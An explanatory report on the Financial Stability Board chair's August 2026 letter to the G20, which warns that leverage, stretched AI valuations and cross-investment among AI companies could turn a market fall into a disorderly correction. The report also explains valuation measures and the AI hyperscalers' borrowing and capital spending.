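# The Financial Stability Board chair's August 2026 warning on AI valuations, debt and a disorderly market correction

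## What the letter says and who sent it

On 31 August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a two-page letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of major economies. The FSB coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Bailey warned that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction that could spread across borders. He pointed to fragile government bond markets, weaknesses in private credit (loans made by investment funds rather than banks and not traded on public markets), and high asset prices, above all for investments tied to artificial intelligence. He also raised a newer worry, that investors were using more borrowed money in the stock market.

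A market correction is a fall in prices after a long rise. It becomes disorderly when prices drop so fast that some holders have to sell at any price, buyers stay away, and prices fall further than the news alone would justify.

Much of the letter dealt with cyber risk. Bailey called the effect of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, on that risk the most immediate concern. The FSB's press release of 31 August 2026 opened with the same subject and listed leverage in markets last of its three headline points. The letter therefore covers AI both as an investment that may be overpriced and as a tool that attackers could use against banks. The two risks are linked because a cyberattack could shake confidence in markets and set off a fall in prices.

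### The Financial Stability Board and its chair

The G20 created the FSB after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks that could cross borders, according to Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (2026). The G20's members produce around 85% of world GDP, according to a Reuters report on 106.5 The Buzz. The FSB brings together their national authorities, international financial institutions and the bodies that write global standards for banks, insurers and markets. Its secretariat is in Basel, Switzerland, at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

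The FSB cannot compel anyone. It sets standards and publishes assessments, then relies on national regulators to act, as The Next Web pointed out in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*. Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, calls it an advisory body. National action can be slow even on agreed rules. In the FSB's letter of 8 October 2025, which reported on a review of 15 years of reform, Bailey told the G20 that its members had still not fully put into effect Basel III, the international rules on how much capital and ready cash banks must hold. A warning letter is unlikely to bring faster action.

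Bailey wrote in October 2025 that if the FSB promptly tells governments and firms where it sees weaknesses, they will be better able to reduce them. On this view, publishing a warning is itself a way to reduce those weaknesses. Who receives it matters because finance ministers and central bank governors hold or answer for most of the powers the FSB lacks.

Andrew Bailey became FSB chair on 1 July 2025 and sent his first letter to the G20 that month (FSB, 2025). He has also been Governor of the Bank of England since March 2020. The Bank has legal powers over British banks, while as FSB chair he can make recommendations and get ministers' attention. He sent the August letter as FSB chair, just before the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. The letter is dated 28 August and was published three days later, as A&O Shearman's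 *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026) records.

### Leverage, valuation, shocks and vulnerabilities

Leverage means holding more assets than one's own money would buy, through borrowing or through derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows the price of something else. The usual measure is assets divided by own money. Suppose an investor has $100, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares. Leverage is 2. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $180, the debt is still $100, and the investor has $80 left. A 10% fall has cost 20% of the investor's money. Leaving interest aside, the rule is

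loss on own money = leverage × fall in price

so at a leverage of 10 the same 10% fall wipes the investor out.

Financial authorities care because of what happens next in the example. After the fall, the investor holds $180 of shares on $80 of their own money. The loss has raised leverage to 2.25, although the investor has borrowed nothing more. A lender with a leverage limit of 2 will now make a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. The investor must either pay down the loan with $10 of new money or sell $20 of shares. If many investors are in the same position, their sales lower the price again and lead to more margin calls. This forced selling can turn an ordinary correction into a disorderly one.

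A valuation is the price of an asset relative to the income people expect from it. A share that costs $100 in a company expected to earn $5 per share each year sells at 20 times earnings. At $200, with the same expected earnings, it sells at 40 times. Valuations are stretched when only unusually good outcomes would justify them. When a valuation is high, even mildly disappointing news can lower the price a lot. But a high valuation can't be used to predict whether or when prices will fall, because the good outcome may arrive.

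A shock is an event that starts a fall, such as disappointing revenue from AI or a jump in bond yields. A vulnerability is a standing weakness that makes the shock do more damage. Leverage is a vulnerability, and it can exist for years without doing harm. Large shocks also often hit a financial system that is sturdy enough to withstand them. In the FSB's November 2025 letter to G20 leaders, Bailey observed that the big shocks of recent years had not led to a loss of financial stability and that credit had mostly kept flowing to the economy. Finance ministers can do little about many shocks, such as wars and cyberattacks, but they can do something about leverage. That is probably why most of what Bailey wrote about markets in August concerns vulnerabilities.

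### The argument about markets

When Bailey sent the letter, conflict in the Middle East had raised energy prices and inflation. According to a summary by the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), he acknowledged that the financial system had held up so far, but noted that borrowing had become more expensive and that prices in several markets were swinging more widely. His argument has five premises.

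1. Government bond markets are fragile.
2. Private credit has weak points.
3. Risky assets are expensive, and the valuations of AI investments are stretched.
4. Leverage in equity markets, the markets for shares, is rising.
5. AI companies and hyperscalers, which run very large cloud data centres (Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are examples), increasingly invest in one another.

Bailey concluded from these that "a large shock or combination of shocks could concurrently trigger multiple vulnerabilities". The blogger Wolf Richter quotes the sentence, along with most of the market passages, in *AI, Leverage out the Wazoo, Sky-High Asset Prices, Private Credit, Interconnectedness*. Richter adds his own remarks in brackets, on subjects such as the size of US Treasury auctions.

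Bailey listed three concerns about government bonds: heavy issuance, shortening maturities and leverage. Heavy issuance requires a steady supply of buyers. Shorter maturities mean that governments must refinance more often. Two-year debt, for example, has to be refinanced five times in a decade, and any of those dates might come when markets are under stress. Bailey had explained the risk from leverage in the FSB's letter of 13 April 2026. A limited number of funds hold large positions on borrowed money and follow similar strategies in several countries. If they all have to sell together, even the main government bond markets could run short of buyers. Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported that the US Treasury had intervened earlier in August to cap yields on long-term bonds, which had reached their highest levels in decades.

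Private credit is a market of roughly $2 trillion, according to an International Monetary Fund estimate that Bailey cited in November 2025. He named three weaknesses in it. Interconnectedness ties the funds to banks and other institutions, so losses can spread. Liquidity mismatch means that a fund has promised to return investors' money sooner than it can sell its loans. Opacity means that outsiders cannot easily tell what the loans are worth. In April, Bailey had argued that opacity is dangerous in its own right because, when one borrower fails for reasons specific to it, investors who cannot see into other funds may assume that those funds are in trouble too.

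His claim that AI valuations are stretched is the least supported part of the published material. The August passages assert it without giving any measure. The April letter gives a little more reasoning: AI companies need very large sums for investments whose returns remain highly uncertain, so they are exposed if financing conditions worsen. This is a sound reason to call the sector vulnerable, but it does not show that prices are too high.

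Bailey was more specific about leverage in equities. He named leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which promise a multiple, often double, of the daily return on a share or index; momentum strategies, which buy recent risers and sell recent fallers; and hedge funds that borrow to invest. All three tend to sell when the market falls. He described the momentum strategies as correlated, meaning they are likely to sell at the same time. Some of the hedge funds also hold government debt, and he thought this would "increase the scope for contagion risk", because a fund that loses money on shares may sell bonds to cover the loss.

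Detlef Glow (2026) checked part of this against LSEG Lipper fund data in *Friday Facts*. He found $230 billion in leveraged ETFs, about 1% of all the money in ETFs worldwide. They took in $15.3 billion in the first seven months of 2026, or 0.85% of all ETF inflows, and Glow saw no significant increase in their use. But their share of the industry rose from 0.94% at the end of March 2026 to 1.32% in June, before falling back to 1.04%. Rising prices probably account for much of that increase, since a fund that doubles the daily return of a rising index will outgrow an ordinary one without any new money. A leveraged fund that grew this way still has to sell as much in a falling market as one of the same size that grew from new money.

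Leveraged ETFs' share of the ETF industry is also a poor measure of the danger, because the effect of forced selling on a share's price depends on how much of that share normally trades. Glow's data don't cover that trading volume, nor do they cover hedge funds or momentum strategies. Glow accepts that large sales of leveraged ETFs could significantly affect markets, and calls the warning justified in general.

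Besides the rise in investors' borrowing, Bailey warned that "leverage is interacting with high valuations and market concentration" in a way that "could amplify a future market correction". He singled out the growing cross-investment between AI companies and hyperscalers. Market concentration is the share of a market's total value that lies in a few companies, and cross-investment makes it worse than it looks. If a cloud company owns part of an AI developer that is also its customer, bad news about the developer lowers both the value of the stake and the cloud company's expected sales. Holding shares in both companies therefore spreads an investor's risk less than it appears to.

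The FSB's press release refers to "AI-related optimism" where the letter refers to cross-investment. The letter is the better text to hold Bailey to because its claim is easier to test: stakes and purchase contracts appear at least partly in company accounts, while nobody can audit optimism.

### A conditional warning

All five premises describe the present, and most can be checked. Anyone can look up how much debt governments issue and how long it runs, and can estimate how much investors borrow. Calling valuations "stretched", however, requires a judgement about future earnings. Bailey made his predictions in the conclusion, where he said only that leverage could amplify a correction and that a large shock could trigger several vulnerabilities together. To support the first, he wrote that leverage strengthens rising markets but "can also intensify declines when sentiment turns", and that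 recent weeks had shown this, apparently referring to the sell-off of July 2026.

The FSB's press release, the shorter summary on its website (2026) and the passages that reporters quoted give no date or probability for a correction, and no estimate of how far prices would fall. Some headlines went further than Bailey did. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* reduces a chain of conditions to one event with one cause.

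His reluctance to give odds may be deliberate. In April he distinguished uncertainty, where it is hard to put a probability on an outcome, from unpredictability, where one may not be able to foresee the outcome at all, and he thought the conflict had increased both. That view is a good reason to leave out a number, but the omission makes the warning hard to prove wrong. A calm year would not refute it, since the shock might not have come yet. A large shock that passed through leveraged, expensive markets without setting off the other weaknesses would count against it, as would good evidence that one of its premises was false to begin with.

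The FSB's press release, its summary and the quoted passages also do not mention a global downturn. Bailey warned of a fall in markets that could spread between countries, and other institutions and commentators linked such a fall to a worldwide recession. When he connected markets and growth in April, he emphasised that share prices could fall if investors came to expect much more damage to the world economy. He did not say how that fall would then affect growth. The nearest he came was a reference to "the provision of critical financial services", which a crisis could threaten.

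### What was new in August

Bailey had been warning the G20 about markets for more than a year, and the August letter repeats much of what he had said. In his first letter, in July 2025, he urged vigilance against disruptive market moves, according to a Reuters report carried by 106.5 The Buzz. In October 2025 he wrote that asset prices had rebounded and might be at odds with an uncertain outlook, "leaving markets susceptible to a disorderly adjustment". He did not connect this to AI. In that letter's section on AI, he discussed banks and other financial firms adopting the technology, listed cyber risk among a few problems, and promised better monitoring. His November letter to G20 leaders does not mention AI.

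By April 2026, Bailey's argument included AI valuations among the prices that had looked stretched even before the conflict in the Middle East. The phrase "double or triple whammy", his name for several vulnerabilities giving way at the same time, comes from his letter that month. His August conclusion restates the idea more formally.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
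| Feared event | "disorderly adjustment" | "double or triple whammy" | "potentially disorderly correction" |
| Valuations | High in general | AI-related sectors stretched | AI-related investments stretched |
| Leverage | Not mentioned | Nonbanks (financial institutions other than banks), chiefly in government bonds | Government bonds and equities |
| Cross-investment among AI companies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Could amplify a correction |
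| AI as a technology | Adoption by financial firms | Not mentioned | Frontier models and cyber risk |

The August letter added leverage in equities and the ties between AI companies and hyperscalers to the market argument. In the Reuters report, Seers similarly treated the passages on AI valuations and government debt as repeats of earlier warnings and the one on equity leverage as an emerging concern. The other large change was the attention to frontier models. Central Banking described the focus on AI as a departure from Bailey's previous two letters, which is a fair description of the emphasis, although the April letter also had a paragraph on AI valuations.

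The passage on equity leverage is short but important. In April, Bailey's concerns were mainly about leverage in funds that trade government bonds and, separately, about AI companies' valuations and how they would pay for their investment. He treated these as two problems that might occur at the same time. In August he described how one could worsen the other, because investors hold expensive, closely linked AI shares with borrowed money and some of them also hold government bonds.

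Bailey wrote to the G20 again in October, before a meeting that the FSB's *Reports to the G20* places in Bangkok. The FSB's announcement, reproduced in Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026), lists heightened volatility in government bond markets, vulnerabilities in private credit and risks related to AI, but not equity leverage.

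## How to tell whether AI valuations are stretched

Bailey gave no measure for his claim that AI valuations are stretched, so testing it requires figures from other sources. Central banks and investors mostly compare share prices with the profits that analysts expect, with the profits of the past ten years, and with the return on government bonds. In late 2026 the S&P 500, the main US share index, was cheaper relative to expected profits than it had been for about three years, but its price relative to past profits was not far below the record set during the dot-com boom, the surge in internet shares that ended in 2000.

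### Why small disappointments move prices a lot

A share is a claim on dividends, the part of its profit that a company pays out to shareholders. If dividends grow at the same rate for ever, then

price = dividend / (required return − growth)

where the dividend is next year's, and the required return is what investors insist on earning each year before they will hold the share. With a required return of 8% and growth of 5%, the difference is 3% and the price is 33.3 times the dividend. If investors come to expect growth of only 4%, the price is 25 times the dividend. One percentage point of disappointment has taken away a quarter of the price.

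A rise in the required return from 8% to 9%, with growth still at 5%, lowers the price by as much as a one-point fall in growth. The required return starts from the yield on safe government bonds, so higher bond yields can lower share prices even when the news about companies is good. If growth falls by a point and the required return also rises by a point, the price drops 40%, to 20 times the dividend.

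Shares in slow-growing companies are less sensitive to changes in expected growth. At a required return of 8% and growth of 2%, the price is 16.7 times the dividend, and cutting growth to 1% lowers it by only 14%. AI shares are among the more sensitive because so much of their value depends on profits that are years away.

The AI boom may also be raising the return that investors require. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee suggested in the November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up inflation-adjusted interest rates around the world. If so, the spending that supports the high growth forecasts also makes distant profits worth less today.

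The formula exaggerates the effect of a temporary setback because it treats every change as permanent. If growth runs at 4% for five years and then returns to 5%, the price should fall by only about 4%. How far a share drops after a bad quarter therefore depends largely on whether investors expect growth to slow temporarily or permanently. Delay also lowers a share's value, because at a required return of 8%, a profit that arrives in ten years instead of five is worth about a third less today. Bailey warned in Zurich on 9 November that investors may be counting on gains that come late or never, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026).

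### Price against expected profits

The forward price-to-earnings ratio divides the price of a share or index by the profits analysts forecast for the next 12 months. The S&P 500's ratio was 17.7 on 5 November 2026, its lowest since November 2023, according to figures from the investment commentator Charlie Bilello in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). It averaged 19.8 over the past five years, 19.1 over ten and 17.6 over fifteen. At the market's peak in March 2000, it was about 25.

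The ratio of prices to expected profits had fallen during 2026 because analysts had raised their profit estimates by 34%, while prices had risen by 7%. These changes imply that the ratio was about 22 at the start of the year.

The measure relies on forecast profits, which can be wrong. If someone buys at 17.7 times expected profits and companies earn a fifth less than analysts predicted, the buyer will have paid 22 times actual profits. Forecasts can also go wrong for all the companies in a boom at once. A chipmaker records its profit when it sells a chip, while the cloud company that bought the chip spreads the cost over several years. During a building boom, their combined profits therefore rise immediately, while much of the cost is recorded later. If the cloud companies cut their orders, the chipmakers' expected profits would fall along with their share prices, so the ratio might look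 no worse than before.

*Markets in Focus* (2026), by the index company MSCI, shows how much an assessment of AI valuations can depend on the measure used. Before AI companies' shares fell sharply in July, many of the infrastructure and model-development groups that would fall most were at or near their highest price-to-book ratios in five years. That ratio compares a company's price with the accounting value of its assets after debts. Their forward price-to-earnings ratios were much closer to average. The two ratios can differ in this way if investors expect the companies to earn unusually high profits on their assets, in which case the earnings ratio is reliable only if that expectation is right. MSCI's averages also go back only to August 2021, so most of the period used for comparison falls within the AI boom.

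### Price against ten years of profits

The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, or CAPE, which the economist Robert Shiller popularized, doesn't rely on forecasts. It divides the share price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, so that a single very good or very bad year doesn't distort the result. In 2009, for instance, the ratio of US share prices to the previous year's profits rose above 100 because profits had collapsed in the financial crisis, even though shares were unusually cheap that spring.

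CAPE was near 39 in early November 2026, more than double its long-run average, according to The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026). Its record is about 44, set in December 1999. The economist Menzie Chinn compared CAPE with forward ratios on 20 November in Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026). Forward ratios had fallen a long way, especially for the "Magnificent 7" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), but CAPE was still very high.

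Much of this gap comes from averaging past profits. For example, a company that earned $5 a share for nine years and $10 in the tenth, with a share price of $200, trades at 20 times its latest profit but 36 times its ten-year average. CAPE greatly overstates how expensive the share is if profits stay around $10, but it gives the better warning if the tenth year was a fluke. CAPE cannot show whether higher profits will last, which is the main uncertainty about AI profits.

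CAPE is also a poor guide to timing. US shares have been above their long-run average CAPE for almost all of the period since the early 1990s, and an investor who waited for it to fall to that average before buying would have missed most of three decades of gains. Leger (2026), in *Shiller CAPE Ratio*, written for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, interprets a high CAPE as a sign of lower long-term returns rather than an imminent crash.

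### The reward for holding shares instead of bonds

The equity risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe government bonds. Rearranging the formula above gives an estimate of the premium as the dividend as a percentage of the share price, plus expected growth, minus the bond yield. A narrow premium means shareholders are accepting little reward for their risk.

Since nobody knows future growth, many analysts take a shortcut by inverting the forward price-to-earnings ratio to get an "earnings yield" and subtracting the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds. At 17.7 times earnings, the earnings yield is 5.65%. With Treasuries yielding 4.86% in early November, the gap was just under 0.8 percentage points. In March 2000 it was about minus 2 percentage points, because shares were more expensive and Treasuries yielded more than 6%.

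The shortcut understates the reward because profits tend to rise with inflation, while the payments on an ordinary Treasury bond do not. US consumers expected inflation of 3.5% over the following year, according to a University of Michigan survey reported in Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). If inflation stayed at that rate for a decade, the bond yield after inflation would be about 1.4%, and the gap would be about 4 percentage points instead of 0.8. The shortcut is more useful for comparing dates than for judging whether a premium is adequate, and those comparisons are useful only if expected inflation has not changed much. Because it uses forecast profits, it also has the same weakness as the forward ratio.

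| S&P 500 | Early November 2026 | Peak of the dot-com boom |
|---|---|---|
| Price to expected earnings | 17.7 | About 25 |
| CAPE | Near 39 | About 44 |
| Earnings yield minus ten-year Treasury yield | 0.8 points | About −2 points |

All three readings were less extreme than in 2000, though CAPE was close to its 2000 level. They cover the whole index, including hundreds of companies that have little to do with AI.

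### What the official reports found

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which Bailey chairs, gave a fuller account in its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) than he did in his August letter. Using data up to 25 June, it found that valuations had become more stretched on some measures since December, though good news about profits had driven part of the rise in share prices. AI valuations depended on forecasts of strong long-term earnings growth, which the committee called highly uncertain. Those forecasts would hold only if companies finished building the infrastructure, kept their access to finance and found enough customers ready to adopt AI.

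Investors' expectations of AI profits had swung repeatedly by the time the Bank of England published its November report on the 26th. Share prices had fallen sharply, but the Bank still considered them high on some measures and heavily dependent on technology companies earning what investors expected, according to *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) in the Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞. The qualification "on some measures" is warranted because the measures disagreed widely that month.

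The European Central Bank named high AI valuations among the threats to the euro area in its review of 18 November, as EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) reported. The US Federal Reserve's rate-setters also raised AI-related risks to financial stability, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). The minutes of their meeting show that some had suggested raising interest rates by half a point in December, which would also have raised the return investors require on shares.

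The International Monetary Fund's emphasis had changed over the previous year. In October 2025 it called valuations stretched, judging that share prices had risen faster than expected profits, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). Six months later, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) attributed the rally that the war had interrupted partly to a surge in profits across many industries and partly to big technology companies' investment. The two assessments are compatible, because prices can rise faster than profits even when profits are growing quickly.

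### How much of the market depends on a few companies

In October 2025 the Bank of England calculated that the five largest companies made up 30% of the S&P 500's value, the greatest concentration in 50 years, according to a report on bbc.bm. The five were Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet and Amazon, all sellers or heavy users of AI. The same month, the IMF judged that concentration had passed its dot-com level.

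US shares made up nearly 55% of global stock market value in 2025, up from 30% two decades earlier, according to the IMF's *Rising financial stability risks*. The S&P 500 covers roughly four-fifths of the US market, so the same five companies probably accounted for about 13% of the world's. Adding Asian chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung would raise the AI-linked share further. A saver who buys a world index fund to spread risk therefore has a sizeable exposure to AI, perhaps without realising it.

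In a concentrated index, losses at a few large companies can outweigh gains at many others. On 4 December 2026, the S&P 500 lost 1.5% even though, as the Associated Press reported, more of its companies rose than fell. Technology shares fell by more than 3.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), and Nvidia fell by 7.8%.

When a few companies make up a large share of the stock market, a mistake in valuing them would affect almost every shareholder. This concentration isn't evidence that they are overpriced, since their high valuations may be justified.

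### Private companies and Anthropic's share offering

The price of a privately held AI developer is even harder to judge. Its valuation usually comes from its latest fundraising, in which a small group of investors negotiates a price that may stand for months. Outsiders see little of its financial accounts. A young company may also have little or no profit, which makes a price-to-earnings ratio useless.

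Reports about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, show how news can affect share prices in these conditions. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to press reports summarised by Xinhua. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, swung from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within one day in Tokyo.

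A more direct test in the public market came on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sold 980 million shares at $83 each. It raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose by 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. At the S&P 500's forward multiple of 17.7, Anthropic would need annual profits of about $99 billion to justify that valuation, or nearly twice OpenAI's annualised revenue, so investors who paid that price were counting on many years of rapid growth.

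The shares fell below $83 within a week, according to Thomas Terrats in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were at roughly $120, about 45% above $83, according to another Fortune article, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The research firm Morningstar had valued them at $92, a figure that appears alongside its *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). On that estimate, the shares were too cheap in their first week and about 30% too expensive in their third.

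Anthropic's long-term prospects can hardly have changed as much as its share price did in two weeks. The swings were probably due partly to the size of the offering, which was only about 5% of the company, so trading in a small part of its shares set the price for all of them. They also fit the formula, in which a modest change in expectations of distant growth moves the price a lot. After two weeks of trading, investors had not settled on a value for the company.

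### Share prices since the August letter

The S&P 500 closed at 7,691.74 on 31 August, the day the FSB published Bailey's letter (24/7 Wall St., *S&P 500 Closes Lower as Dow Leads the Selling on August 31*, 2026). Markets were calm. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, had gained 3% over the month (Business Standard, *US stocks edge higher in August, Nasdaq rises 3% in the month*, 2026).

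Share indices peaked in early October and then mostly fell. In one week of November, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to the Dow Jones report that Morningstar carried. Prices recovered part of the loss, but on 27 November the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

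On 4 December the S&P 500 closed at 7,297.07, about 5% below its level on the day of the letter. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large companies, was also down nearly 5%, at 50,760.79, and the Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,186.78. Some AI shares had done much worse. Oracle was at its lowest for more than three years, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 12% in a day.

A 5% loss over three months is mild for the broad market. Investors usually call a fall a "correction" only if it is at least 10% from a peak. Analysts had also been raising their profit forecasts, so US shares were probably less stretched relative to expected earnings in December than when Bailey wrote.

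### Is there an AI bubble?

In a bubble, an asset's price keeps rising beyond what its income can justify because buyers expect to sell it for more later. Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian, put the probability that AI shares are in a bubble at 70% in November, after answering "not yet" in January (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, Fortune). Lamont looks for four signs: high valuations, a widespread belief that prices are too high but will keep rising, money pouring in from new investors, and companies selling large amounts of new stock.

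The most visible change in 2026 was the sale of new stock. Lamont reasons that a company's owners know its worth better than outsiders do and sell when outsiders offer too much. Anthropic's offering fits that pattern, but it also fits the simpler explanation that AI companies sell shares because data centres are expensive. A wave of share sales by companies with no pressing use for the money would be much stronger evidence of a bubble.

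The columnist Justin Fox, whom Chinn quoted, was less definite. He expected years of falling valuations to follow the long rise in US shares since 2009, and thought the rise might already have ended with the October peak.

The investment strategist Ed Yardeni (2026) took the opposite view in *GLOBAL MARKET CALL* on 22 November. He saw the sell-off as a chance to buy because global profits were booming while valuations fell. He argued that South Korean share prices implied a collapse in profits that analysts did not expect. Morningstar's analysts also thought that TSMC and the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials had become significantly undervalued. 24/7 Wall St. called the claim that the S&P 500 was expensive "stale math", but added that much depended on whether profit forecasts held.

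Sales growth in MSCI's August figures gives the optimists some support. Sales at AI hardware companies had grown by about 35% over the year, while their own capital spending had grown by about 13%. At companies that supply data-centre infrastructure, sales had grown by 30% and capital spending by 3%. MSCI concluded that July's fall came from investors abandoning a crowded trade, not from weaker business.

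The same figures also reveal a weakness in the optimists' case, however. Cloud computing was the only part of the AI industry where capital spending had clearly grown faster than revenue, but cloud companies are among the hardware makers' main customers. Part of the growth in hardware sales therefore comes from cloud companies' spending, which can last only if people and businesses eventually pay enough for AI services to cover it.

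That makes revenue from final customers the most useful evidence, and OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn counts against the optimists. Two months of results from one company do not settle the matter, especially as press reports linked them to a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2, and customers may have gone to a competitor. The evidence available in early December supports a narrower claim than Lamont's. US shares as a whole were not obviously overpriced if analysts' forecasts were right, but AI companies' share prices left little room for error in those forecasts.

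### Do official warnings come too early?

A common objection to warnings like Bailey's is that officials issue them years before anything happens and people who act on them lose money. The best-known example supports this objection. On 5 December 1996, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. CAPE was about 28 at the time, its highest since 1929.

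The S&P 500 closed at 744 on the day of Greenspan's speech. It rose for more than three years, more than doubling to 1,527 in March 2000, and then fell 49% to 777 in October 2002. Even at that low, the index was about 4% higher than on the day of the speech, and shareholders had received almost six years of dividends. An investor who sold all their shares because of Greenspan's remark and waited for the crash would have gained nothing.

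The warning did eventually prove right for technology shares, where enthusiasm was greatest, though it took nearly six years and prices almost quadrupled first. The Nasdaq Composite rose from about 1,300 at the time of the speech to above 5,000 in 2000, then fell to 1,114, about 14% below where it had started.

The recent record is similar so far. The Bank of England was already calling share valuations stretched on 2 October 2024, according to investingLive's *Bank of England warns of global asset price risks* (2024). The S&P 500 was then at about 5,710. It fell to about 4,980 the following April, after the United States announced new tariffs, but had set a new record by the end of June. In December 2025 the Bank compared US valuations with those before the dot-com crash, as the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reported. Even after the losses of November 2026, the index was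 about 28% higher than when the Bank gave its October 2024 warning.

Frequent warnings also make it hard to give officials credit when prices fall. Falls of 10% or more are common, so one will often follow a warning within a year or two even if the warning contained no insight. The October 2026 peak came only about five weeks after Bailey's letter, but he and the Bank had been saying much the same for at least a year, so the timing is weak evidence of foresight.

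The objection is much stronger against using these warnings to decide when to sell than against issuing them. Regulators need time to limit borrowing or strengthen banks, so a warning at the peak comes too late. Greenspan's Federal Reserve could limit borrowing by setting the share of a stock purchase that investors could pay for with a broker's loan. The limit was 50% when he gave his speech and still 50% when the market peaked in 2000.

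## How AI companies borrow and invest in one another

AI companies need future revenue to justify their share prices and, increasingly, to repay debt. Bailey said little about that debt in August. SiliconANGLE's *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks* (2026) reported that he had pointed to the role of debt in circular deals. But *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes a sentence of his that begins, "The issue is not simply that investors are borrowing more", so that sentence is about people who borrow to buy shares. Bailey had raised the AI companies' own financing in April, and the Bank of England returned to it in November.

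### Why building costs more than the companies earn

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets. The big technology companies used to have so much that they spent tens of billions of dollars a year buying back their own shares. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants’ Cash Reserve Shrinks Amid $725 Billion AI Investment*, they also paid for the first few years of the AI boom mainly out of income.

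Fast growth can use up that cash even if every data centre is a good investment. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on data centres in the first year, $20 billion in the second and $40 billion in the third. Each $10 billion brings in $3 billion a year for five years, starting the year after construction, for a total of $15 billion. In the third year, the company takes in $9 billion and spends $40 billion. It still reports a profit of $3 billion that year, because accountants spread the cost of each data centre over its five-year life.

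The hyperscalers' spending has grown almost that fast. In October 2025, Meta expected to spend $70–72 billion that year (Meta, 2025). By July 2026, it expected to spend $130–145 billion (Meta, 2026). The table shows the companies' approximate 2025 spending, taken from their results; their 2026 plans, as collected in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026); and the leases they had signed by mid-2026 that had not yet begun.

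| | Capital spending, 2025 | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Leases signed but not begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131 billion | $220 billion | $137 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | Up to $205 billion | $85 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | About $170 billion | $329 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | Up to $145 billion | $279 billion |

The four companies' combined spending is due to rise by about 80%, from roughly $410 billion to as much as $740 billion. SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion more. Of these five companies, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

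Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in that quarter. Its capital spending was $51.4 billion, or 121% of its operating cash flow, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. That left free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion, compared with minus $5.9 billion the quarter before. Alphabet expects its spending to reach about $300 billion in 2027, according to Gerut (2026) in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

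Morgan Stanley analysts expected the gap to persist. According to a September summary by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, they forecast that the hyperscalers would spend more than $1.2 trillion in 2027 while their operations brought in about $1 trillion.

Shareholders have supplied part of the missing money. Alphabet spent $28.3 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it bought back none and sold about $50 billion of new stock (Alphabet, 2026). Selling shares is the safest way for a company to fund a risky project, because it never has to repay the money. But it leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, and so far it has not raised enough to make borrowing unnecessary.

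### More than $3 trillion of commitments

Capital spending figures don't include what the companies have promised to buy or rent later. In October 2026, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of such commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Future leases made up $1.3 trillion and other orders $1.9 trillion, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion.

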